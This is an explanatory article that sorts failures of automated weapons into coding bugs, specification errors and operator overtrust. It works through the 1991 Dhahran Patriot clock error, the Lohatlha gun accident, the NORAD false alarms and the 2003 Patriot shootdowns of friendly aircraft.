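# Coding bugs, specification errors and operator overtrust in automated weapon failures

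## What counts as a coding bug, a specification error or operator overtrust

Automated weapons use software for part of the detecting, identifying, aiming or firing. The term also covers software that selects or recommends targets. On 22 March 2003, a US Army Patriot air defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq and killed both crew. The Patriot's computer had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars, and the soldiers at the console had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The British board of inquiry counted the computer's classification criteria, the Patriot crew's training and a fault in the jet's radio equipment among the contributory factors (Ministry of Defence, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, 2004).

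Weapons that can select and engage targets under defined conditions, without a person firing each shot, have existed for decades. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from a US technology policy group, lists the Phalanx gun that defends ships at close range, the US Navy's Aegis air defence system, the Patriot, and the Harpy, a munition that loiters in the air until it finds a target. When such a weapon hits the wrong target or misses the right one, there are usually three possible explanations: the program was faulty, the program correctly followed bad rules, or the crew trusted the machine too readily. Each needs a different remedy. Testing for programming errors won't catch a badly chosen rule, and better code won't help a crew that never questions what its screen shows.

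### Three causes

A hypothetical battery guards an airfield against missiles. Its designers require it to fire on anything approaching faster than 500 metres per second. Friendly jets return at about 300 metres per second.

Suppose the radar reports speed in knots and the programmer forgets to convert it to metres per second. A jet flying at 300 metres per second is recorded as 583, which is above the threshold of 500, so the battery fires. This is a coding bug, a fault in which the program does not do what its specification requires. The specification is the statement, written or implied, of what the system must do and under what conditions.

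Now suppose the programmer converts the units properly, but the designers had slow missiles in mind and set the limit at 250. The jet is still lost. This is a specification error, in which the program does what its designers specified but the specification is wrong or incomplete. A rule based on speed alone would be incomplete even with a better limit, because it leaves out height, direction and whether the object answers a radio challenge.

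Computer scientists have long distinguished coding bugs from specification errors. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues hold that a service fails either because it does not comply with its functional specification or because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. They also call a fault dormant until it produces an error. If only transport planes flying at 150 metres per second use the invented airfield, the unit error stays dormant, because 292 knots is still under the limit. A year without errors is therefore weak evidence that the code is right.

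Either fault makes the crew's screen show a friendly jet as a missile. Suppose the battery cannot fire until an operator approves, and the operator approves even though the flight schedule on the desk shows a jet due on that bearing at that minute. This is operator overtrust, which means relying on a machine's output more than its reliability and the other available information warrant.

Overtrust means relying on a system more than the evidence warrants, so an operator can be wrong without having overtrusted. Suppose the battery flags 99 in 100 missiles and wrongly flags 1 in 100 friendly aircraft, and that 500 friendly aircraft and one missile come past in a day. The crew will see about five false alarms and one true one, so any single alert has roughly a one-in-six chance of being right. An operator who has heard "99 per cent accurate" and fires on that basis alone is overtrusting. If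 fifty missiles come past instead of one, about nine alerts in ten are right, and the same decision is far easier to defend, even if it kills a friendly pilot.

Overtrust stems from a tendency that psychologists call automation bias. An article in the defence publication War on the Rocks defines it as favouring information from automated systems over information from other sources. People with this bias may follow wrong advice (errors of commission) or miss what the machine did not flag (errors of omission). *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) warns that it can lead otherwise knowledgeable users into obvious mistakes. Overtrust is a judgement about a single decision. Because researchers measure automation bias across many people and decisions, evidence for the bias does not by itself show that a particular crew overtrusted its system.

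### Assigning a cause

Three counterfactual questions help to place an accident. Each changes one thing and leaves the rest as it was.

- Would code that met the specification have prevented the harm?
- Would a correct specification have prevented it?
- Would a competent operator, with the information and time on hand, have rejected the output?

More than one answer can be yes. In the invented case with the unit slip and the flight schedule, either correct code or an operator who looked down at the desk would have saved the jet. The practical course is to record one main cause and the contributing causes, meaning factors without which the accident would not have happened, whether or not an inquiry names them as the main one. The British defence minister Ivor Caplin said much the same about the Tornado in a statement printed in Hansard (2004), the record of Parliament: "no single cause was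 to blame". Some accident researchers go further and doubt that accidents ever have a single cause. Picking the main cause takes judgement in any case, as Avižienis and colleagues recognise by defining a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

Asking about each fault separately can miss both when they occur together. Suppose the battery has both a limit of 250 and a missing conversion. If only the code is corrected, the jet's speed of 300 still exceeds 250, and if only the limit is corrected, to 500, the unconverted speed of 583 knots still exceeds it. The answer to each question is therefore no, although either fault alone would have been enough to bring the jet down. When every separate answer is no, the questions need to be asked again with the corrections combined.

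A more serious problem is that it is too easy to answer yes to the specification question, since a rule never to fire would have saved every friendly aircraft that a Patriot ever hit. Johnson and Holloway, in *Questioning the Role of Requirements Engineering*, regard it as hindsight bias to reason that the requirements must have been at fault because engineers would have prevented the accident had they foreseen it. A "correct specification" therefore has to let the weapon still do its job, and somebody must have been able to write it with the knowledge of the time. The Tornado board's criticism meets these conditions fairly well. The board compared the classification criteria, which covered many kinds of radar-homing missile from around the world, with the threat already known from Iraq, and concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter.

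Johnson and Holloway also show that the line between code and specification can move. They examine a Boeing 717 whose engine shut down in flight after both channels of its electronic controller failed. On one channel, unused memory that should have held binary ones had partly flipped to zeros, and the controller's self-checks failed. The choice to fill that memory with ones could be called a matter of detailed design that no requirement needed to mention, or a breach of an earlier requirement to withstand flipped bits. The label depends on which document the investigator treats as the specification. Either way, blaming software alone would have been incomplete, because cracked solder joints had disabled the other channel.

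Hindsight also distorts judgments about operators. After a second Patriot shootdown in 2003, of a US Navy F-18, an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer in charge because, in its view, there had been enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot for some 35 years, calls this an obvious example of hindsight bias. What a competent operator would have done depends on what was on the screen at the time, how long the crew had and what their trainers had taught them to expect.

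### Firing modes, IFF and training on data

A Patriot battery's radar detects and identifies objects and sends the data to a computer control station, which manages the launch. According to Brookings' *Understanding the Errors Introduced by Military AI Applications*, the missile then flies towards a calculated intercept point and tracks the target with its own radar as it closes in. The system has two firing modes. In approval mode, which Hawley calls semi-automatic, it will not fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Automatic mode exists because ballistic missiles arrive too fast, and the calculations are too complex, for a person to take part in each step.

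Other terms describe nearly the same thing. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* uses "human in the loop" for weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected, and "human on the loop" for weapons that an operator can monitor and halt. The US Department of Defense's 2023 directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, calls the first kind semi-autonomous and the second operator-supervised. These terms may change, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and annual reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

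How a crew uses a weapon can differ from what the weapon is able to do. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the American firm Anduril's Altius drone, which can carry out a whole mission by itself. But in a 2023 interview, the firm's chief executive described an operator making the final decision on each target.

Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a radio exchange that identifies friendly aircraft. A ground station or another aircraft sends a signal, and the aircraft's equipment replies. The five IFF modes include Mode 1, an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq, and Mode 4, which is encrypted. A valid reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft may have broken equipment or may not have been challenged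 in the right mode. The Patriot's criteria for hostile missiles included the lack of a reply.

In the examples so far, a person wrote the rule. A learned system gets its behaviour mainly from training on data. Engineers collect many examples, such as radar tracks, and label each one "missile" or "aircraft". The program starts as a formula with many adjustable numbers. It produces a label for each example, and a training procedure measures how far the labels are off and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. After many passes, the formula sorts the examples well and, if training succeeds, also sorts new tracks that resemble them. Nobody has chosen a speed limit, and the formula may contain no single number that corresponds to one.

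The formula can fail when the conditions of use differ from those of training, a problem engineers call distribution shift. If every jet in the training data approached at high altitude, the examples provide little evidence of how the formula will classify one that comes in low, and testing it on more tracks from the same collection will not reveal the problem. Weapons that recognise targets with AI are already in use. Just Security cites Ukrainian intelligence on the V2U, a Russian loitering munition from 2025 that can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator.

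### Causes outside the scheme

Code, specification and overtrust do not exhaust the ways in which a weapon can go wrong. The Department of Defense's definition of failure runs from human error and software coding errors to communications degradation, cyber-attack, jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". The two Patriot shootdowns alone supply several causes that belong to none of the three headings:

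- **Hardware faults.** The Tornado's IFF did not answer, most likely because its power supply had failed, and the crew had no warning of it.
- **Set-up mistakes.** The battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes, so it could not fall back on the unencrypted challenge.
- **Bad input data.** Electromagnetic interference gave the radar a false ballistic missile track shortly before the F-18 was lost.
- **Human error that is not overtrust.** The officer in charge that night ordered launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the order amounted to an order to fire.

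Distrusting a machine when it is right also belongs here. Hawley calls this under-trust and expects it to do the most harm in a mass missile attack, when operators who hold the system back may let missiles through.

These causes seldom act alone. A broken IFF set is a hardware fault, but a weapon that treats a missing reply as evidence that an aircraft is hostile needs a rule for friendly aircraft that cannot reply. If the designers left that rule out, there is also a specification error, which an investigator who looks only at the broken part will miss. Interference raises the same issue, because the designers must specify what the software should do with a doubtful track.

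### The evidence and its gaps

Official inquiries are the richest source on single accidents, since investigators can examine wreckage and recorders and question witnesses, but the public gets less detail. The British summary on the Tornado is six pages long and covers only the British board, although the US Army investigated in parallel. Inquiries are also slow. The British Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-First Report* records that after one British tank fired on another near Basra in March 2003, killing two soldiers, the board of inquiry did not convene until the military police had finished their investigation in May 2004. When an American A-10 aircraft hit a British vehicle three days later, Britain delayed its own board to wait for the US report. Neither case involved an automated weapon, but inquiries into automated weapon accidents go through the same institutions.

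Most investigators have a stake in what they find. Armed forces examine their own equipment and crews, and the Ministry of Defence summary ends by praising the conduct of the war. Hawley, the most candid insider on Patriot, spent his career with the Army and had warned in 1992 against relying on automatic mode, so the shootdowns bore out his own prediction. Auditors have less of a stake. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, examined a battery that failed at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia during the 1991 Gulf War. Press reporting can cover operations that no government has opened to inquiry, but it relies on sources whom readers often cannot check.

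There are also very few cases. Hawley counts two friendly aircraft among eleven Patriot engagements in the 2003 war. If those engagements were independent, which is a generous assumption, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the underlying rate of engagements against friendly aircraft would run from about 2 to 52 per cent. Accident statistics from civilian industries and the records of self-driving cars contain more cases, but none from combat. Controlled experiments can isolate what makes people accept wrong advice, but the volunteers usually face no missile threat. Tests of learned systems can measure how accuracy falls when conditions change, though only for the changes the testers thought to try.

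## The Patriot failure at Dhahran in 1991 and the evidence on coding bugs

On 25 February 1991, in the last days of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. Alpha Battery, the Patriot unit protecting the air base there, never fired at it. GAO reviewed the Army's analyses and parts of the program, and traced the failure to an error in how the battery's computer kept time.

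### From a rounding error to a missed Scud

A Patriot radar first sweeps a wide stretch of sky. When it detects an object that resembles a Scud, the computer predicts where the object will be at the next look and sets a range gate, an area around that position. The system then processes only the signals from inside the gate. If it detects an object there, it confirms the object as a Scud. If the gate is in the wrong place, the radar finds nothing in it and the system treats a real missile as a false alarm.

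The computer predicted the object's position from its speed and the time since the last detection. The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second from when the system started, so after an hour it read 36,000. The program multiplied this count by 0.1 to get seconds. The computer, a 1970s design, held numbers in registers (small storage slots) of only 24 binary digits, or bits.

No finite string of bits can hold 0.1 exactly. Binary fractions are sums of halves, quarters, eighths and so on, and the sum for one tenth begins 1/16 + 1/32 + 1/256 + 1/512 and never ends, much as a third never ends in decimals. The computer had to cut it off somewhere. The computer scientist Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, worked out that the stored value was too small by one part in 2^20, or about one in a million. One tenth of a second divided by 2^20 is about 0.000000095 seconds, and that is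 the error in each tick. In 100 hours the clock ticks 3.6 million times:

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds

GAO gives the timing error as 0.3433 seconds. Multiplying this by the missile's speed gives the shift in distance, but GAO's numbers look inconsistent. Its example speed for a Scud, 3,750 miles per hour (about 1,676 metres per second), gives a shift of about 576 metres, while its table lists 687 metres. GAO does not state the speed used for the table, but 2,000 metres per second (about 4,470 mph) reproduces every row.

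| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in GAO's table (metres) | Shift at 3,750 mph (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 6 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 46 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 115 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 276 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 576 |

The higher speed, 2,000 metres per second, is plausible. Iraq was firing the Al-Husayn, a Scud modified to fly around 600 kilometres, roughly twice as far as the Soviet original, according to the Washington Institute's *Assessing Iraq's Al-Husayn Missiles*. *Deadly Round-Off Error*, a student paper by Saǧlam (2016), gives a Scud's top speed as 4,500 mph. Someone therefore probably used 2,000 metres per second in the calculations and gave 3,750 mph in the text as a round figure.

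Either speed puts the missile well outside the gate. Officials at the Patriot Project Office, the Army office in Alabama that maintained the software, told GAO that the system loses a Scud once the gate has shifted by 50 per cent. The gate shifts by 20 per cent in eight hours, so it reaches that limit after about 20 hours. Alpha Battery had been running for more than 100 hours, so the shift was about five times the limit. Rounding 0.1 to the nearest value the register could hold, instead of truncating it, would have cut the error to a quarter, but the shift at 100 hours would still have exceeded the limit.

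Skeel spotted a puzzle in this. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, so the absolute time on the clock shouldn't matter. Suppose two pulses come one second apart after 100 hours. The program records the first at 359,999.6567 seconds instead of 360,000, but it records the second about 0.3433 seconds early as well. Subtracting one time from the other leaves an error of about a millionth of a second, in which a Scud travels two millimetres.

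Skeel inquired further and found the explanation in the wartime modifications. To cope with fast ballistic missiles, programmers had added a subroutine (a reusable piece of program) that converted clock time more accurately. The program needed it in about half a dozen places, but the programmers did not insert it in all of them. The computer therefore subtracted a time converted the old way from a time converted the new way. In the example, that means 360,001 minus 359,999.6567, or 1.3433 seconds instead of one. The computer would look for the Scud 687 metres too far along its path.

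So the harm came from replacing the crude conversion in only some places. If the programmers had left it everywhere, the two errors would have cancelled, and if they had replaced it everywhere, there would have been almost no error. Skeel does not name the people he asked, and GAO does not mention the subroutine. But some such mixture of conversions is needed to explain the gate's drift, which Israeli crews had observed.

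### Two weeks between the first report and the patch

The Israeli data reached the Patriot Project Office on 11 February, two weeks before the attack, and included the 20 per cent shift after eight hours. Army officials thought the Israeli experience was atypical because they assumed that other users did not run their batteries for eight hours or more at a time. They confirmed the loss of accuracy and, on 16 February, released modified software that corrected for it. However, they did not use the Israeli figures to calculate when the system would stop working, although the calculation was simple. The shift grows linearly with running time, so 20 per cent after eight hours implies 50 per cent after 20 hours.

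On 21 February the office warned Patriot users in a message that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and that a software change was on its way, but it did not specify how many hours was too long. Officials told GAO they had presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough for it to lose targets, so more detailed guidance seemed unnecessary. Such guidance would have been easy to follow, because turning the system off and on again takes 60 to 90 seconds and sets the clock back to zero.

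Saǧlam, drawing on trade press from 1991, writes that the cassettes carrying the software left an American air base on 23 February and reached Riyadh on the 24th, without the highest delivery priority. They arrived in Dhahran on the 26th, the day after the Scud struck. The Army blamed the delay on the difficulty of arranging transport in wartime.

### Coding bug or specification error?

Code that met its specification would have kept the range gate on the missile and given the battery a chance to fire. It is less certain that the battery would then have saved the barracks. Skeel notes serious doubts about the Patriot's ability to hit Scuds, and Saǧlam cites a separate GAO finding of strong evidence for a destroyed warhead in only about 9 per cent of the war's engagements. That figure is not a hit rate, but it is a reason to be more careful about attributing the deaths to the timing error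 than about attributing the failure to engage to it.

A correct specification might well have prevented the failure, since a requirement to run for several days would have given testers a reason to leave the system on that long. The Army ran an endurance test of that kind after the war. A written limit of, say, eight hours between restarts would also have worked, even with the faulty code.

Operator overtrust is the easiest explanation to rule out. According to Saǧlam, the crew expected the missile because a unit further forward had tracked it, but their own equipment did not show it. They had no false output to reject and no target to aim at. They could have restarted the computer earlier that day if anyone had told them that 20 hours was too long to run it. The project office misjudged run times because it relied on an untested assumption about how crews behaved.

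One of the two remaining explanations is a specification error. The Patriot's designers expected it to operate in Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 mph, and to move every few hours to avoid detection. After eight hours, the clock error for a target at that speed comes to about 18 metres, so the 24-bit clock was good enough for that job. In the Gulf, the Army kept the batteries in permanent positions, left them on for days and used them against missiles more than twice as fast. On this view, the program met a specification that had gone out of date.

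This is a good argument about the original program, but if Skeel is right, that program would not have lost the Scud. The modifications introduced the fault, and the programmers who wrote them knew that the targets were Scuds. They added the subroutine to convert time accurately wherever tracking needed it, and the finished code did not do that. A careful programmer reading the code would have seen that a call was missing and added it, without having to ask how long batteries stayed switched on. The fault was a coding bug in the ordinary sense, because the code did not do what its programmers intended.

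The coding bug is therefore better regarded as the main cause, and the unexamined assumption about run times as a contributing cause. A causal graph, which maps every factor an accident needed, would have to include both, because long running turned a fault that did little harm in the first few hours into one that left the battery unable to track the incoming missile. This ranking depends on Skeel's account. If the imprecise clock was instead a deliberate compromise made in the 1970s, the specification should rank first, because the code then contained no slip, only a design that nobody had revised for its new use. Skeel's account is more convincing because it explains why the errors did not cancel.

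The evidence for the mechanism is strong in either case. GAO examined the tracking programs and the machine instructions that caused the inaccuracy, and checked the Army's correction by redoing the calculations. Nobody recorded what Alpha Battery's computer did that evening, so the link to this missile is inferred from the code and how long the system had been running. A shift five times the limit makes that inference fairly safe.

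### Lohatlha, where suspicion fell on the software

The Patriot failure at Dhahran shows that a coding bug can disable a weapon when people need it, but a single case doesn't establish that such bugs are common. Other accidents that at first looked like software failures turned out to have other causes.

On 12 October 2007, during an exercise at the South African army's training centre in Lohatlha, a twin-barrelled Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun swung out of line and fired along a row of other guns, killing nine soldiers. The next day, Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis (2007), in *9 killed in army horror*, described a wildly swinging computerised gun that had emptied its magazines and sprayed hundreds of shells. The technology news site ITWeb reported that the defence force was looking into a possible software glitch, although a military spokesman had said the problem was assumed to be mechanical.

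The suspicion had some basis. Richard Young, an engineer whose firm had worked on upgrades to South Africa's air defence guns in the 1990s, told ITWeb that he had seen a gun go out of control several times during trials. He also said he had heard at the time that Oerlikon had warned against fully automatic control of this model. South Africa was then under an arms embargo and automated the guns without the manufacturer's involvement.

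The defence minister, Lekota (2007), soon gave parliament a different explanation in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*, saying that the guns were on their manual setting that day. In manual mode the crew aims the gun and clamps the barrel in place; the computerised safety boundaries are part of the electric mode. The gun involved had just jammed, and technicians had repaired it while the others went on firing. When it started again it swung to the left, and one barrel fired 15 to 20 rounds in under a second, far fewer than the newspapers had described.

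In January 2008 the minister announced the board of inquiry's finding that a link between the lever that selects the hand drive and the gearbox that turns the gun had broken. Engelbrecht (2008), in *Software acquitted*, reported that the board and the police had both attributed the accident to a mechanical error and ruled out a software glitch and human negligence. Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, reported that inspectors found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of this type, and that a similar gun abroad had a pin failure that the manufacturer never reported to South Africa.

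Broken pins in ten guns are physical evidence that a programming error does not easily explain. The manual setting also makes a software fault less likely. But the public has only the minister's summary of the findings. The Mail & Guardian's *Row brews over Lohatla shooting report* (2008) recorded an opposition party's complaint that the finished report remained secret, and Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha Report* carries the same party's demand that a later minister, Lindiwe Sisulu, publish it. Press accounts of the findings name the part that broke but do not explain what made the barrels turn. Young came to suspect that the gun lacked end-stops, the devices that should have kept it from turning outside its permitted arc. If he was right, their absence would be a set-up mistake or worse, but not a coding bug. Mechanical failure is the best-supported explanation, and no public evidence supports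 a software fault.

### The 46-cent chip at NORAD

The other well-known case involves a warning system, which does not fire weapons. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at the US Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and seconds later many more. The duty controller sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The data came from the computers of NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for missile attack, but the satellites and radars had detected no missiles.

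US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) reported in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that the cause was a faulty integrated circuit in a device that put NORAD's warnings into message form. NORAD continuously sent test messages to check that the lines to the other command posts were working. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The faulty circuit replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random, so one command post might see 200 missiles while another saw 2,020 or none.

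The broken chip was a hardware fault, but the decision to test a line by sending an attack warning with the numbers left at zero was a specification error. The program sent what its designers had specified, and in that format a single wrong digit could make a routine test look like an attack. NORAD also could not see what it was transmitting to the other posts. It later changed the format and added a display of outgoing messages. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) also attributed the failures partly to software design and insufficient checks on outgoing warnings.

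Operator overtrust played little part. Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were false, because the sensors showed no attack, the numbers followed no sensible pattern and the posts were seeing different things. The bomber crews started their engines because standing instructions required an alert on any indication of attack. NORAD later had the controller's instructions changed to require him, under most conditions, to first compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors.

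Some doubt remains about the hardware finding, because NORAD could not make the suspect circuit fail again in tests. The defence secretary reported this to President Carter in a July 1980 memorandum, included in the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents, *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). An earlier memorandum, the US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), referred to a failure in "the computer hardware or software". It also described a program change, made after 3 June, that was supposed to catch any repeat. The change did not stop the false warnings from returning on 6 June, and the bomber crews started their engines again. It may have contained a coding bug, or its specification may have defined too narrowly what it should look for, but the memorandum gives too little detail to tell.

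Hart and Goldwater list four NORAD false alarms in 1979 and 1980 that each led to a conference of senior commanders. The faulty chip caused one. In the others, a radar misidentified a falling rocket body as a missile launch, simulated attack data entered the live system, and a Soviet training launch produced an unusual predicted path. Twenty years earlier, a radar in Greenland had reported a missile attack after picking up echoes from the moon. The echoes were real, so the most likely fault is that nobody had specified how the system should handle them.

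No coding bug has been confirmed in any of these alarms or at Lohatlha, although people had suspected the computers involved. The known faults in the two Patriot shootdowns of 2003 were in classification rules, equipment and orders. A handful of famous accidents cannot establish how common coding bugs are, and public inquiries may miss some because a missing line of code, unlike a sheared pin, leaves no mark on the wreckage. To find it, investigators need access to a program that the armed forces or the manufacturer control. The first sign of the fault at Dhahran came from recorders that Israeli commanders had attached to their own batteries. American commanders also had recorders but left them disconnected because they feared the recorders would shut the Patriots down.

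## The Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, twelve years after a Patriot battery at Dhahran lost track of a real missile, Patriots reported missiles where there were only friendly aircraft. They shot down two jets, killing three airmen, and the pilot of a third jet attacked a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to that jet.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, counted up to 62 American and allied Patriot batteries in the campaign. The batteries were assigned to stop tactical ballistic missiles, which are short-range weapons such as the Scud. They had no air defence role but could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. In 30 days the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

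The Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, or about one in every 20,000. For nine in ten of their engagements to be against real missiles, they could have wrongly fired on only one.

### The Tornado and the rule for anti-radiation missiles

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait at 2:48 a.m. local time. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol on their screen indicating that an anti-radiation missile was heading straight at them. They sent an IFF challenge, got no answer and fired. Their missile hit the jet at 17,938 feet, just after the pilot had begun to descend. FlightGlobal put the range at 25 kilometres.

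According to the Ministry of Defence summary, the Tornado's flight profile met the Patriot's broad, worldwide criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles as the jet began descending towards the base.

The actual limits are not public, but two hypothetical missiles show how a broad rule can cover a landing jet. One dives at 30 to 60 degrees and 600 to 900 metres per second. The other glides in at 3 to 15 degrees and 200 to 350 metres per second. To cover both with a single range for each quantity, a rule has to include any angle from 3 to 60 degrees and any speed from 200 to 900 metres per second. A jet in level flight falls outside the angle range, but one descending to land at 4 degrees and 220 metres per second matches the rule. If the enemy has only the diving missile, the designers can narrow the rule to 30 to 60 degrees and 600 to 900 metres per second, which excludes the landing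 jet by a wide margin.

A friendly aircraft's direction of flight did little to protect it, because aircraft returning to a base may fly straight towards a battery near the base. The board found that the Tornado might have taken a different route if the planners who wrote the return procedures had considered where the Patriots were and where their missiles could reach.

That left a friendly aircraft on this flight path dependent on IFF, a single piece of radio equipment. The board concluded that an encrypted Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the engagement. But the Army had good reason to know that such equipment often failed to identify aircraft. The Defense Science Board wrote that Mode 4 had performed very poorly in Iraq and that this was "not exactly a surprise", since many training exercises had shown the same. It was puzzled that the deficiency never attracted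 enough support for a robust fix. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* applied the "not exactly a surprise" remark to the problem behind the shootdowns in general, but in the Defense Science Board's summary it refers to Mode 4.

An Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) gave one reason for the failures. In earlier tests and exercises, so many radars had challenged the aircraft that their transponders, which answer such challenges, became overloaded. A rule that treats a missing reply as a sign of hostility is unreliable when friendly aircraft often fail to reply.

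The rules of engagement did not make up for the weakness in the software. They allowed the battery to fire in self-defence at an anti-radiation missile, and the board judged them not robust enough to stop a crew from engaging a misclassified friendly aircraft. The rules were also a specification, written for people instead of a computer, and a crew that followed them would fire on a friendly jet if its IFF had failed and its descent matched the criteria.

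The crew also had little outside information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached battalion headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The board thought that a wider view of the airspace would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?* reported that no Iraqi aircraft were flying. Aircraft launch most anti-radiation missiles, so an operator who knew that Iraq had none in the air would have had reason to doubt the symbol.

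The board found that the crew had about one minute to decide, whereas Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's human-factors work on the weapon, gives less than ten seconds. A jet flying at 250 metres per second needs 100 seconds to cover 25 kilometres, which fits the board's figure better, though Hawley may have meant only the last stage of the decision. The board also found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. But the crew could not have known that, and if it had been a missile, it would have come closer while they waited.

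CBS News reported that US commanders at first suggested a computer "glitch" had caused the Tornado shootdown. The board's account suggests that a coding bug was not the cause, because the jet met the programmed criteria and the computer labelled it accordingly. A correct specification would probably have saved the jet, but this conclusion depends on the board's judgement, because its summary does not include a rerun of the Tornado's track under tighter criteria.

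It is harder to say that a competent operator would have held fire. The symbol, the lack of an IFF reply and the rules all favoured firing, and the crew had no other picture to check the screen against. The main cause was therefore a specification error. The failed IFF, the missing communications and the crew's training also contributed.

### The F-16 that attacked a Patriot radar

On 24 March, a US Air Force F-16 was flying about 30 miles south of Najaf, Iraq, when a Patriot radar locked on to it. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* described the lock as preparation for firing. The pilot fired first and damaged the radar with an AGM-88 anti-radiation missile. US Central Command reported no American casualties, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*.

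Each side had misidentified the other. CBS News reported that the pilot believed the signal came from an enemy missile system. Robert Riggs, a Texas television reporter who was with the battery, recalled a white flash and said everyone there thought Iraqi mortars were hitting them.

According to Government Executive, the crew had left the Patriot operating automatically so they could take cover, and the radar then misidentified the F-16 as an enemy. It is unclear what kind of threat the computer classified it as, what criteria it used, and how close it came to launching, so there is too little information to tell whether the code or the specification was at fault.

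If the crew had taken cover, nobody was at the console to reject the classification, and the crucial decision was the earlier one to leave an automatic weapon unattended, within two days of the Tornado's loss. That looks like overtrust, but the crew may have had few good options, because staying at the console exposed them to attack and switching the system off would have left the troops they were protecting without a defence.

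Patriot radars locked on to allied aircraft on other occasions too. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes an account by the air-power analyst Lambeth, in which the crews released chaff, strips that confuse radar, and manoeuvred hard. They also called the airborne control planes to get the battery to break the lock.

### The F/A-18 and the order to make launchers ready

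After the Tornado was lost, commanders had batteries put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode, but no missile would launch until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley thinks commanders wanted a chance to review each engagement again before firing. But with the system in automatic mode, an order to bring launchers to ready could also trigger a launch.

Just after midnight on 2 April, two Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier from central Iraq. According to Central Command's summary, as described in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery identified a jet as an Iraqi missile and notified the battalion's command centre, which also designated it a missile. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, also identified the jet as a missile and decided it was heading towards the battery, and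 each report made the other units more confident.

*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), citing unnamed sources, describes what the second battery's crew saw. Their screens showed a ballistic missile that several batteries were tracking, with a launch point in Iraq and an impact point at the crew's own position. It didn't resemble any of the false tracks they had seen. They could have opened another display to check whether the object was flying at missile or aircraft speed, but two Patriots launched before anyone did.

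Central Command's summary says that the command centre ordered the launch. According to Hawley, who had access to the classified inquiry reports, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, and the automatic mode turned that order into a launch. Riggs's sources support this account, which explains how a cautious order could lead to a launch that the officer had not decided on.

The accounts also disagree about what the radars detected. Central Command says operators mistook the jet itself for a missile, while Hawley says interference created a false track. In Hawley's account, the PAC-3 interceptor therefore had no missile to find when it switched on its seeker, but the F/A-18 was close enough for the seeker to pick up.

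Postol, in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, proposed a way for such a track to arise. A radar measures distance by timing an echo. If a pulse from a neighbouring Patriot radar bounces off an aircraft and arrives a ten-thousandth of a second after the radar's own echo, the computer may record a second object:

extra distance = 300,000,000 m/s × 0.0001 s ÷ 2 = 15,000 metres

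The radar divides by two because it assumes that the pulse went out and back. At certain aircraft heights and distances between radars, this ghost would seem to have the height, speed and rate of descent of a ballistic missile. Postol, a missile-defence specialist at MIT, offers this as a hypothesis. It fits Hawley's mention of interference, but neither account proves that a second Patriot radar caused this track.

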